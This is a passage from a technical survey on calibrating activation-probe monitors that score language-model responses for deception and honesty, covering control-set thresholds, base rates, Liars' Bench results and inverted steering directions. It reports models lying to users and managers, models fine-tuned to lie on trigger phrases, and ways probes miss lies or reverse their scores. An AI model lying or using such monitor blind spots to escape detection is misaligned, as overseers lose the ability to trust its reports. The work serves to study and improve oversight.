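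Gao uses a stricter standard, which requires 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the budget. The simplest way to meet it is to set the threshold at the highest score in the control set. For a budget of α, this fails only if all m control responses fall outside the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ if the responses are independent. That probability is at most 5% with at least 59 control responses for a 5% budget, or 299 for a 1% budget. With 1,000 control responses and a 1% budget, the threshold has to be the fifth-highest score, although the tenth-highest would give an FPR of 1% on average. For 95% confidence in both ends of a signed score at once, the thresholds have to be the fourth-highest and fourth-lowest scores.

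A small control set lowers recall. The benchmark in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a monitor can recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm. Gao re-examined it with only 69 control inputs, so the threshold for a 5% budget had to be the highest control score. That threshold flagged just 1% of the harmless test inputs but caught only half of the high-stakes ones. In another test, of an agent operating business software, Gao had 23 independent controls, too few even for a 10% budget. The monitor raised no alarms, and Gao did not count its FPR of zero as a success.

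The controls must also be scored the same way as live responses. Apollo Research's deception probe averages its token scores over each response, and its reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% FPR. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code apparently set the threshold on individual tokens pooled across all control responses. When they set it on response averages instead, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

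Even a large and correctly scored control set can't guarantee the FPR on traffic that differs from it. Gao's monitor for prompt injection predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. With 100 control cases, Gao could be 95% confident that a threshold set for a 10% FPR budget had a true FPR of at most 8.9%. The FPR on the test cases was 18.7%. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.2% of the time, so the control and test cases probably differed.

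With a signed score, a shift can raise false alarms at one end and lower them at the other, which partly hides the change in the combined rate. Suppose a change in traffic raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, false alarms rise from 1% to 2.1% at the deception end and fall from 1% to 0.4% at the honesty end. The combined rate rises only from 2% to 2.6%, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error in 1,000 responses, so a team should track each end separately.

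### Rare lies and common honesty

Precision falls as a behavior gets rarer, and the behaviors at the two ends may not be equally common. Take 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are lies and 10,000 are cases where the model had a reason to mislead but was honest. These numbers are invented, but some imbalance of this kind is likely. With 90% recall and a 1% FPR at each end, the results are:

| | Deception end | Honesty end |
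|---|---|---|
| Responses with the behavior | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 48% |

The two ends have the same recall and FPR, but about half of the honesty alarms are correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred deception alarms. The FPR would have to be about 0.009% for half of the deception alarms to be correct at the same recall. Certifying a threshold with that FPR would take about 33,000 control responses by Gao's standard.

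A behavior's rarity also affects the probabilities a probe should give. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), a classifier's probabilities reflect the class balance of its training data unless training reweights the classes. A probe trained on equal numbers of deceptive and non-deceptive responses therefore behaves as if half of all responses were deceptive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) corrects for this by multiplying each class's probability by the class's share in deployment divided by its share in the training data, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

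For a response with a deception probability of 0.99, when 1 response in 10,000 is a lie, the two products are

deceptive: 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.000198
not deceptive: 0.01 × 0.9999 / 0.5 = 0.019998

and the corrected probability is 0.000198 / (0.000198 + 0.019998), or about 0.01. The response is about 100 times as likely to be a lie as an average one, but it is still probably not a lie. To reach a corrected probability of one half, the probe would need an original probability of 0.9999.

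The correction assumes that the class shares differ between training and use but that each class looks the same in both. This is doubtful for a deceptive-versus-honest probe, because its training data contains none of the recipes and code that make up most live traffic. In the example above, honest answers under temptation outnumber lies by 100 to 1. Correcting for that ratio turns 0.99 into about 0.5, but this is the chance of deception only given that the response is either a lie or an honest answer under temptation. About 99% of the traffic is neither, and adjusting the class shares adds no information about responses missing from the training data.

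### Three maps from scores to probabilities

The usual way to turn a score into a probability is Platt scaling, a logistic regression on the score itself. In the version that *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses, the input is the log-odds of the original probability, log(p/(1 − p)), so a score that is already calibrated passes through unchanged. For a logistic probe, the raw score is already in log-odds, and the map is

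log-odds of deception = a·s + b.

The slope a corrects a probe's overconfidence or underconfidence, and the offset b corrects for the base rate. Without the offset, a score of zero would always mean 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of leaving out the offset, though for confidence that models state in words and not for probes. A slope alone could not bring any stated confidence below 50%, which left an average gap of more than 0.25 between confidence and accuracy for two small models whose accuracy was near chance. On one set of science questions, Gemma3-1B's average gap fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with a slope alone and to 0.030 with an offset as well.

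A single slope assumes that a unit of score is equally strong evidence at both ends. It may not be. Each unit above zero might triple the odds of deception while each unit below zero reduces them by only a tenth. A map with separate slopes allows for this:

log-odds of deception = a₊·max(s, 0) − a₋·max(−s, 0) + b.

The team fits the map again with honesty labels to get a probability of honesty. The two probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so both can be low for a soup recipe that scores in the middle of the scale.

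However, both probabilities still depend only on s, so any two responses with the same signed score get the same pair. A joint model is the four-state softmax classifier described earlier, applied to two scores, s_D for deception and s_H for honesty, instead of the whole activation. The value for each state, before the softmax, is

v_k = a_k·s_D + c_k·s_H + b_k.

The chance of deception is the sum of the probabilities for "deceptive only" and "both", and the chance of honesty is the sum for "honest only" and "both".

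The mixed response from the earlier worked example shows how much the second score can add. Suppose 97% of responses are neutral and 1% fall into each of the other states, with the same scatter as before. If we have only the signed score of the average mixed response, the best possible estimate of the chance of deception is 3%, because far more neutral responses than mixed ones score near that value. With both scores, the chance of deception is 98% and the chance of honesty is 95%.

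The joint model needs more labels because it has nine parameters to fit, compared with two for the single-slope map and three for the version with separate slopes. It also needs labelled mixed responses, which may be as hard to find as lies. If a team has only a few dozen confirmed lies, the single-slope map may well be the most accurate of the three, except on mixed cases.

Whichever map a team chooses, it should fit the map on one set of responses and check it on another. *Confidence scores for gated automation* splits its labelled data into ten parts, fits the map on nine, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. It chooses thresholds in the same way.

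### Good ranking with poor probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor halved the log-odds it assigned to every response, a probability of 0.99 would become 0.91 and one of 0.9 would become 0.75. The AUROC would stay the same, even though at most one of the two sets of probabilities can be calibrated.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured this for probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions in four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Their measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups responses by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps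 weighted by group size. The probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on textbook prose. Across all models and styles, the average ECE was

- 0.341 for the raw probabilities,
- 0.135 after Platt scaling,
- 0.234 after isotonic regression, a more flexible map that can take the shape of any rising staircase.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression overfitted, which is plausible because they had only about 100 statements to fit each map. The test sets were equally small, so some of the remaining error may be sampling noise. If 100 statements with probabilities near one half fell evenly into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.12. The raw ECE of 0.341 is too large to come from sampling noise alone.

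The best cutoff was no more stable than the probabilities. For one model, the cutoff that best balanced recall against false alarms ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

Linear probes can be well calibrated. In a small test from *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two kinds of probe for machine-written text had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.010 or less on abstracts, Reddit posts, reviews and news. Deception probes may be harder to calibrate, because their training examples are usually staged and differ more from the responses they will monitor.

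A calibration map fitted to one dataset can make calibration worse on another. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a harmfulness score from a model's attention patterns. The score had an AUROC of 0.985 on prompts like those in its training data, but it was overconfident. Platt scaling shrank its log-odds by almost half and reduced its ECE from 0.045 to 0.009. They then applied the same map to English prompts that had gone through a round of translation. The score ranked these prompts just as well, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the map raised its ECE from 0.041 to 0.171.

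In Gao's prompt-injection study, one monitor ranked cases well overall, with an AUROC of 0.922, but caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack at the threshold for a 5% budget. A high AUROC is compatible with this failure because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag half of all traffic. Gao also retrained a refusal-predicting monitor to perform well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% budget did worse than the original, so this kind of training isn't a reliable fix.

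### Why each end needs its own check

A map fitted to deception labels can be perfectly calibrated and still contain no information about honesty. Suppose it assigns a deception probability of 0.0001 to every response in the lowest tenth of scores, and 1 in 10,000 of those responses is a lie. The calibration check would give the same result whether the rest were all candid admissions or all recipes, so honesty labels are needed to tell these cases apart.

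A single summary figure can also hide a failure at either end. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a constant prediction can look well calibrated because it matches the average. In the earlier example, a monitor that gave every response a 0.0001 chance of deception would have an ECE of zero but would be useless. A more dangerous failure is a large error confined to the few responses above the upper threshold. Suppose the monitor gives all of these roughly 10,000 responses a 50% chance of deception, when only 0.9% are deceptive. They are only 1% of the traffic, so they add about 0.005 to the ECE, far below the 0.05 that people often treat as the limit for good calibration. The team should therefore compute the error separately for responses above the upper threshold, below the lower one and in between.

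In a test on synthetic data, a detector clearly worked at only one end. Wieciech and colleagues tested their Sign-Aware SAE on data built from 128 known axes in 512 dimensions. Each axis was active 5% of the time and was positive in 70% of those cases, with larger and more variable values on the positive side. For each end, they computed the factor by which an SAE's estimates had to be multiplied to match the true values, which is ideally 1.

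| Type of SAE | Latents | Factor at positive end | Factor at negative end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gated SAE | 128 | 0.588 | −0.051 |
| Ordinary Gated SAE | 256 | 1.017 | 1.037 |
| Signed SAE with soft threshold | 128 | 1.243 | 1.256 |
| Sign-Aware SAE | 128 | 1.039 | 1.055 |

The ordinary SAE with 128 latents had one latent per axis, and its estimates were rough for positive values and worthless for negative ones. Someone who checked only the positive end would have missed the failure at the negative end. With two latents per axis, the ordinary SAE was accurate at both ends. The Sign-Aware SAE matched that accuracy with one latent per axis and half as many latents in total. The soft-threshold version also allows negative values, but its estimates were about 20% too small because it subtracts its threshold from every active value.

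"Calibration" in this test means getting the size of a value right, not matching probabilities. A latent could measure an axis perfectly while a value of 3 meant a 90% chance of deception in one kind of traffic and 1% in another. The accuracy didn't fully carry over to real activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, where the Sign-Aware SAE's typical scale factors were about 2 to 3, although the two ends agreed to within 0.05. A uniform scale error doesn't affect thresholds set on control responses, because standardizing removes it.

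### A test of alarms in both directions

Wieciech and colleagues also tested two-ended thresholds using simulated readings from 1,024 sensors. The normal readings were random noise. An anomaly shifted a reading along some direction, either forward or backward, and the monitor had to detect the shift and tell which way it went.

Their procedure resembles the one at the start of this section. They standardized each latent on normal readings and set thresholds at the 99th percentile of each tail. For each reading, they took the largest amount by which any latent exceeded its upper threshold as the score for "high" anomalies, and did the same with the lower thresholds for "low" anomalies. They then set a second threshold on each score to bring its overall FPR to 1%. Without that last step, 128 independent latents that each flagged 1% of normal readings at each end would together flag 72% of them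 at each end. A team that runs several deception detectors side by side has the same problem.

Recall depended almost entirely on the directions the anomalies followed. When they followed 128 axes taken from a reference Sign-Aware model trained on the same normal data, recall was about 99.8% in both directions along the axes. When they followed random directions or the principal components of the data (the directions along which it varies most), recall was 1% to 2%, hardly better than the 1% expected from false alarms alone.

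The near-chance results are not surprising in a 1,024-dimensional space, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given latent. A shift of five standard deviations along that direction moves the latent by only about 0.16 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from noise. The normal readings in this control test also varied equally in every direction, so no axis was more useful for the SAE to learn than any other.

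The high recall came from a favorable setup. The anomalies followed axes taken from the same kind of model as the one being tested, and the researchers scaled each shift so that it had about the same effect on the reference model. Ordinary SAEs were also near chance on these axes, but an ordinary SAE might have done better on axes taken from it. The test still shows that a single signed score can be used to detect anomalies accurately in both directions at a strict FPR if the anomalies lie along its axis.

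For a behavior monitor, that condition is hard to meet. The simulation contained no text and no lies, so it gives no evidence that honest and deceptive responses shift a model's activations in opposite directions along one latent. In the blinded audit of real latents, the two ends rarely had opposite meanings. A probe's direction is at least learned from labelled examples of the behavior, but a latent chosen without labels may be nearly perpendicular to the behavior's direction. Both thresholds could then hold their 1% FPR on control responses while the monitor missed almost every lie, and only labelled examples at each end would reveal the problem.

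## Finding false alarms and reversed scores

A monitor can keep its FPR low on ordinary responses and still score lies below honest answers. An average over several datasets can hide such a reversal, so a team should test each kind of deception separately. It can run five checks in this order:

1. Compute the AUROC on each dataset and look for values below 0.5.
2. Measure the FPR on each dataset's own honest answers.
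3. Compare lies with honest answers that use the same words.
4. Compare the AUROC with those of random directions on the same examples.
5. Add and subtract the direction while the model writes, and see whether the effect on its behavior has the expected sign.

### The direction of the score on each dataset

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. Two of the seven datasets come from models fine-tuned to lie, and the other five rely on prompts.

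Al Zami and colleagues examined all five prompted datasets for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They compared the benchmark's own probe, which learns from instruction pairs and reads layer 20, with a probe they trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model. They also tested a persona direction that Mahadik and Skapars had proposed earlier in 2026, the average of eight deceptive roles minus the average of seven honest ones. These are the AUROCs:

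| Dataset | What the model lies about | Benchmark's probe, layer 20 | Same kind of probe, layer 40 | Persona direction, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, to persuade a user | 1.00 | 0.972 | 0.940 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.717 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.936 | 0.148 |
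| Insider trading | Whether it traded on a tip | 0.93 | 0.338 | 0.988 |
| Instructed deception | Facts, when told to lie | 0.95 | 0.971 | 0.959 |
| Average | | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.750 |

On the knowledge-report dataset, both layer-20 scores ranked honest answers above lies. Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC there from 0.12 to 0.88 but lower it on insider trading from 0.93 to 0.07. Moving the probe to layer 40 corrected the ranking on the knowledge-report dataset but reversed it on insider trading. The average rose by almost 0.1, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the new reversal.

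Reversals are more dangerous for a signed score than for a separate deception detector. If lies get low scores, a detector that flags only high scores misses them. A signed score with a second, low threshold may also label them as honest.

Probe scores can also be reversed on models other than Llama. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, five kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on the knowledge-report dataset, at both depths tested. A probe trained on half of that dataset reached 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to separate the two classes. One of the five kinds of probe could use products of activation values, so more flexibility did not help.

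On Qwen2.5-72B, the persona direction had an AUROC of 0.094 on the same kind of lie. Al Zami and colleagues suspected that Qwen was playing its roles badly, because a judge rated only 28% of its responses as fully in character. Rewriting the prompts raised this to 69%, but the persona method still transferred worse between datasets than ordinary probes did. The cause of Qwen's reversal remains unknown.

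### False alarms among honest answers

A threshold that flags 1% of everyday answers may flag far more of the honest answers a model gives when it could have lied. Al Zami and colleagues found an extreme case while trying to repair the persona direction. The eight published deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, control what others find out, but none of them denies knowing something. So the researchers added four roles that deny knowledge they have, such as a feigned novice, and six honest counterparts, three that don't know the answer and admit it and three that know it and give it.

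A direction built from the ten new roles alone had an AUROC of 0.919 on the knowledge-report dataset at layer 40. At the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca answers, it caught 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest answers in which the model said it didn't know, but none of the honest answers in which it said it knew. The honest "don't know" answers made up only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so the overall FPR was about 6%, and the balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of honest answers that pass, was still 0.910.

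Adding the ten roles to the original fifteen gave a widened persona direction with nearly the same AUROC, 0.912. But at the same threshold, the widened direction was no better than chance on this dataset.

To distinguish poor thresholds from poor detectors, Al Zami and colleagues also gave each dataset its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its honest answers. The widened direction caught 47% of Llama's lies on average, the best result among the six detectors and four models they tested this way. On the other models, the best detector caught an average of 43% of lies for Gemma-3-27B, 23% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen.

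Allowing a 10% false positive rate raised the widened direction's recall on Llama to 77%, but few teams could review that many false alarms. Dataset-specific thresholds also require labelled honest answers from every setting, which a team monitoring live traffic rarely has.

### Answers with identical wording

Of the 139 lies in Llama's knowledge-report dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. Honest denials are rare there, so a detector could do well by recognizing denials without telling true ones from false ones. For a yes-or-no score with recall R and false positive rate F, counting ties as half, the AUROC is

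½(1 + R − F).

Flagging every denial requires no access to activations and gives R = 125/139 = 0.899 and F = 135/2,000 = 0.068, for an AUROC of 0.916. The widened persona direction's AUROC of 0.912 is therefore no evidence that the direction detects lying.

The same arithmetic may explain the reversals at layer 20. A score that put every denial at the honest end of its scale would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916 = 0.084. The benchmark's probe (0.12) and the original persona direction (0.148) were not far above that, so both may have given low scores to denials in general.

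Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by keeping only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. At layer 40, the AUROC was 0.715 for the original persona direction, 0.712 for the direction from the new roles and 0.721 for the widened one. These values are above 0.5, but the lies and honest answers still respond to different questions. For example, if the questions the model could answer were more often about chemistry, a score for chemistry would also separate the lies from the honest answers.

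Fine-tuned models need one more control, because their training can change the text as well as the activations. Al Zami and colleagues ran the original model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. Liars' Bench includes a group of models fine-tuned to answer falsely when a certain kind of phrase appears in the prompt. For a Llama model in this group, a detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.937 on the original model's. The original model had not learned to lie in this way, so the detector could have relied on the trigger phrase in the text.

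### Comparison with random directions

An AUROC above 0.5 can also occur by chance. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same responses with 1,000 random directions and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the AUROCs. On Llama's identically worded answers, the top of this range was 0.733, higher than the AUROCs of all three persona directions.

On the full knowledge-report dataset at layer 40, the range of AUROCs for random directions reached 0.926. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, and some of the largest variation probably reflects whether the answer is a denial, which many random directions therefore pick up. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so the range is roughly symmetric around 0.5 and its lower end is about 0.07. An AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 here would not be surprising for a direction unrelated to lying.

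A team that tries many candidate directions will find some that pass by luck, as in a search through SAE latents. Here, about one useless direction in 40 will pass.

Random directions are also a weak comparison for a direction built from role-play, because they lack its information about style and character. Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a published collection, divided them into groups of the same sizes as their own, and built persona directions from those groups. The widened direction averaged 0.899 over the five datasets, well above the 0.814 that marked the top 2.5% of the random groupings. Its AUROC on the knowledge-report dataset was not exceptional. The ten new roles had raised the average by 0.101, which was not exceptional either, because about one in six random additions helped as much.

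It also helps to compare a detector with a direction for a different trait. One such direction, built from flatterers, cheerleaders and similar roles minus critics and skeptics, used no deceptive roles. At layer 40 it still had AUROCs of 0.998 on the convincing game, 0.985 on insider trading and 0.948 on instructed deception, but only 0.167 on the knowledge-report dataset. High scores on the first three are therefore weak evidence that a detector responds specifically to deception.

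### A separate direction for knowledge

A false denial of knowledge has two parts: the model knows the answer, and it says that it doesn't. Persona directions mostly respond to the second part, so Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for the first:

1. They had Claude Opus write 60 general questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, about private and unrecorded details of real places.
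2. They put each question into the benchmark's own template, which asks the model only whether it knows the answer.
3. They inserted a scripted denial as the model's reply, once as "I do not know the answer." and once in slightly different words.
4. They took the difference in means over the replies, answerable minus unanswerable.

As with instruction pairs, the wording of the reply cannot separate the two groups. The high end corresponds to lying only because a denial is false when the model knows the answer. The direction is built without labelled lies.

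The questions themselves still differ, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. A second set of questions in matched pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The direction from the second set had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and performed about equally well.

The table gives AUROCs at each model's middle layer for answers with the same wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same.

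| Model | Lies, honest answers | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Sum of knowledge and widened persona scores | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78, 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494, 729 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435, 128 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34, 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, where 34 lies were too few to be conclusive. This is consistent with the direction measuring what the model knows. But it could be measuring something related, such as how obscure a question seems, because the honest denials in the benchmark are about questions that have answers, while the direction's training questions have none. On Llama, an ordinary supervised probe at the same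 layer did about as well, scoring 0.779.

The direction was less reliable elsewhere. On Llama, its AUROC for the whole knowledge-report dataset fell from 0.865 to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of the direction that responds to the wording of denials. On Gemma, its scores were reversed for instructed deception (AUROC 0.277) and for a separate set of lies (AUROC 0.236). At the Alpaca threshold on Llama, it flagged 23% of honest answers across the five datasets.

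Liars' Bench also has models fine-tuned to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. The direction's AUROC was 0.861 on the Llama version, just above the upper limit of the random range (0.824), but 0.440 on the Mistral version.

Al Zami and colleagues divided the knowledge score and the widened persona score by their standard deviations on Alpaca answers, then added them. In an idealized case, a false denial gets one point for knowledge and one for denial, while an honest denial or an honest claim to know gets only one point, so the sum should rank false denials highest.

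Adding the knowledge score helped mainly where the wording was the same. The sum averaged 0.906 across Llama's five datasets, too close to the widened persona direction's 0.899 to call an improvement. At a 1% false positive rate on each dataset's honest answers, the sum caught 38% of the lies, compared with 47% for the persona direction alone.

The sum had a higher average than a supervised probe at the same depth on all four models, though both were near chance on Qwen. The probe did better on other lies, with an AUROC of 0.971 against the sum's 0.960 on a separate set for Llama, and 0.932 against 0.625 on one for Gemma. In the lie-detection competition Aletheia's Quest, the sum would have placed 16th of 30 and the probe 5th on the eight datasets that the researchers could test.

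This experiment combines two components of lying rather than pairing a deception detector with an honesty detector, so it can't show whether such a pair would do better than one signed score.

### A causal test of the sign

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that reduce a behavior when added to a model's activations, even though high scores on those directions go with the behavior. They studied attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking, they computed a difference-in-means direction in every head. They then kept the heads whose directions detected the concept with an AUROC above a threshold, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 depending on the model and concept.

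Torop and colleagues next added and subtracted different amounts of each direction and measured how often the model chose the answer that expressed the concept. In one Qwen 2.5 14B head, the direction for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They collected three inverted directions for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They picked the strongest cases, so the 45 examples do not show how common inversion is.

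A direction can both detect a behavior and suppress it if the component corrects for that behavior. A running air conditioner is good evidence of a hot day, but turning it on cools the room. Similarly, a head might become active when the model leans toward wealth-seeking and then reduce that tendency. This is only a possible explanation, and Torop and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

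They did find a way to recognize inverted directions without generating text. They add an amount α of a head's direction and measure the effect on later heads that also detect the concept:

response(α) = (average change in the later head's score) / (standard deviation of that score across ordinary prompts).

They take the slope of this response as α increases and average it over the later heads. Adding the concept in one head usually makes it look more present in later heads if the direction is normal, and less present if the direction is inverted. The sign of the average slope correctly classified 82% of the 90 directions they had collected, half of which were inverted.

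Torop and colleagues then applied the test to a standard steering method that adds the directions of several heads at once. They reversed the sign of any head with a negative average slope. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

Teams should determine a direction's sign for monitoring separately from its sign for steering. An inverted direction can still be an excellent detector, because high scores accompany the behavior. But if a team chose the monitor's sign from a steering test on such a direction, the monitor would flag honest responses and pass deceptive ones. If the team chose the steering sign from the detector, steering toward honesty could make the model more deceptive. Most monitors read a whole layer's activation rather than a single head's, and Torop and colleagues did not test whether whole-layer directions can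 also be inverted.

Al Zami and colleagues ran a small test on whole-layer activations. Llama answered questions in 27 role-play scenarios that gave it an unfavorable fact and a reason to hide it. An AI assistant that did not know which direction the researchers had added scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for disclosing the fact. These are the averages:

| Direction | Steered toward honesty | Steered toward deception |
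|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Original persona direction | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Widened persona direction | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Supervised probe | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Two random directions | 0.43 and 0.46 | 0.48 and 0.52 |

Both persona directions had the expected causal sign. Steering toward deception had a larger effect than steering toward honesty, which produced changes that could be due to chance. The steered answers also copied the deceptive characters' style, so the directions may work partly by changing style. Despite its correct causal sign, the original persona direction was a weak detector on the knowledge-report dataset, with an AUROC of only 0.593 at the same layer.

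A label such as "the lying end" can be misleading, as the knowledge direction shows. In another small run, Al Zami and colleagues subtracted this direction while Llama answered questions about whether it knew something. Denials rose from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave the same answers when asked directly. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. Among denials, a high score is evidence of a lie, yet lowering the score made the model deny knowledge it had. Both results make sense if the direction represents knowing, so that a high score is evidence of a lie only when the model also denies knowing.

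### Whether the labels are right

A low AUROC can also mean that some answers labeled as lies are not lies. The simplest cause is an error in the answer key. Both harm-pressure datasets use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP with a model that lacked the usual refusals. The model disagreed with the official answer to 20% of the questions and classified another 10% as having several correct answers or none. The researchers' own spot checks suggested a similar error rate.

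In the harm-pressure choice dataset for Llama, the checking model disputed the official answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all these labels were the wrong way round, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only

½(1 + 0.66 − 0.13) = 0.765.

The knowledge direction reached 0.830 on this dataset. So either many of the disputed labels are right, or some other difference between the two groups raised the score.

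A false statement may be a reflex even when the answer key is correct. Smith and colleagues compare three cases: a stick insect whose body misleads predators, a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. An observer can distinguish the dog's behavior from the poker player's by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behavior changes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner is probably following a habit.

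Safety training teaches models to turn down hazardous requests, and Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly have, perhaps without being aware of it. If the denials in the knowledge-report dataset ("I do not know the answer") are a trained form of refusal, a deception probe that gives them low scores may be right about the model's intent, even though the benchmark counts those scores as errors. A team that still wants to catch such denials should label them as false denials of knowledge and train a probe on that label.

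A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. The effect disappeared when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, so Gemini was probably not just following instructions. In that case, "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake. By contrast, models assigned characters by MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, almost always dropped them when asked to stop role-playing. The two kinds of prompt look alike, but a lie label may be wrong for the first because the model believes the claim, and for the second because it treats the exchange as fiction.

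Fine-tuning a model to lie does not guarantee that it holds the belief it denies. Cooney and colleagues tested earlier models that supposedly had a secret belief about the user's gender, using tasks such as translations in which grammar depends on gender. A model that should have believed the user was female treated the user as male 23% of the time. Asking the model doesn't solve this either, since unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct said it had a hidden objective that no one had trained into it.

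Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed a contrary belief. A probe built by Apollo's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these lies, down from 0.85 on lies elicited by prompts. The balanced accuracy of a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROCs fell less, to 0.75 for both probes, so badly placed thresholds caused part of the loss in accuracy.

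A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the selection gave it an advantage because every remaining lie was visible in that reasoning. Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on written reasoning also count all unspoken deception as honest. A detector that recognizes only openly stated plans to deceive would therefore look perfect on such labels.

Even if lies were labeled correctly, a detector that looks for conflict between what a model believes and what it says could miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful belief, as Haralambiev argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

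The strongest evidence of a lie is an action that contradicts it. In the insider-trading dataset, the model trades on a tip and then tells its manager that it had no inside information. But the prompt casts the model as a trading bot named Alpha, and Smith and colleagues question whether it believes it is misleading a real person. A team building its own test set can ask about the same fact in several neutral ways, vary what the listener already knows, and look for actions that depend on the belief. Cases that remain unclear belong in a third group, separate from the lies and the honest answers, so that they do not distort the AUROC or the threshold.

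## Evidence from monitors built for live traffic

The best-documented monitors for production traffic look for misuse and don't measure an opposite behavior. Signed scores with a label at each end have appeared mainly in studies of models' personalities and in an experimental chat interface.

### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with attacks are hard to separate from legitimate ones because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

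The training prompts were short, but users of a coding assistant may paste in entire repositories. The researchers therefore placed attack requests before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. They also built harmless prompts of the same kind, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are the error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
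|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error also covers other test sets. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

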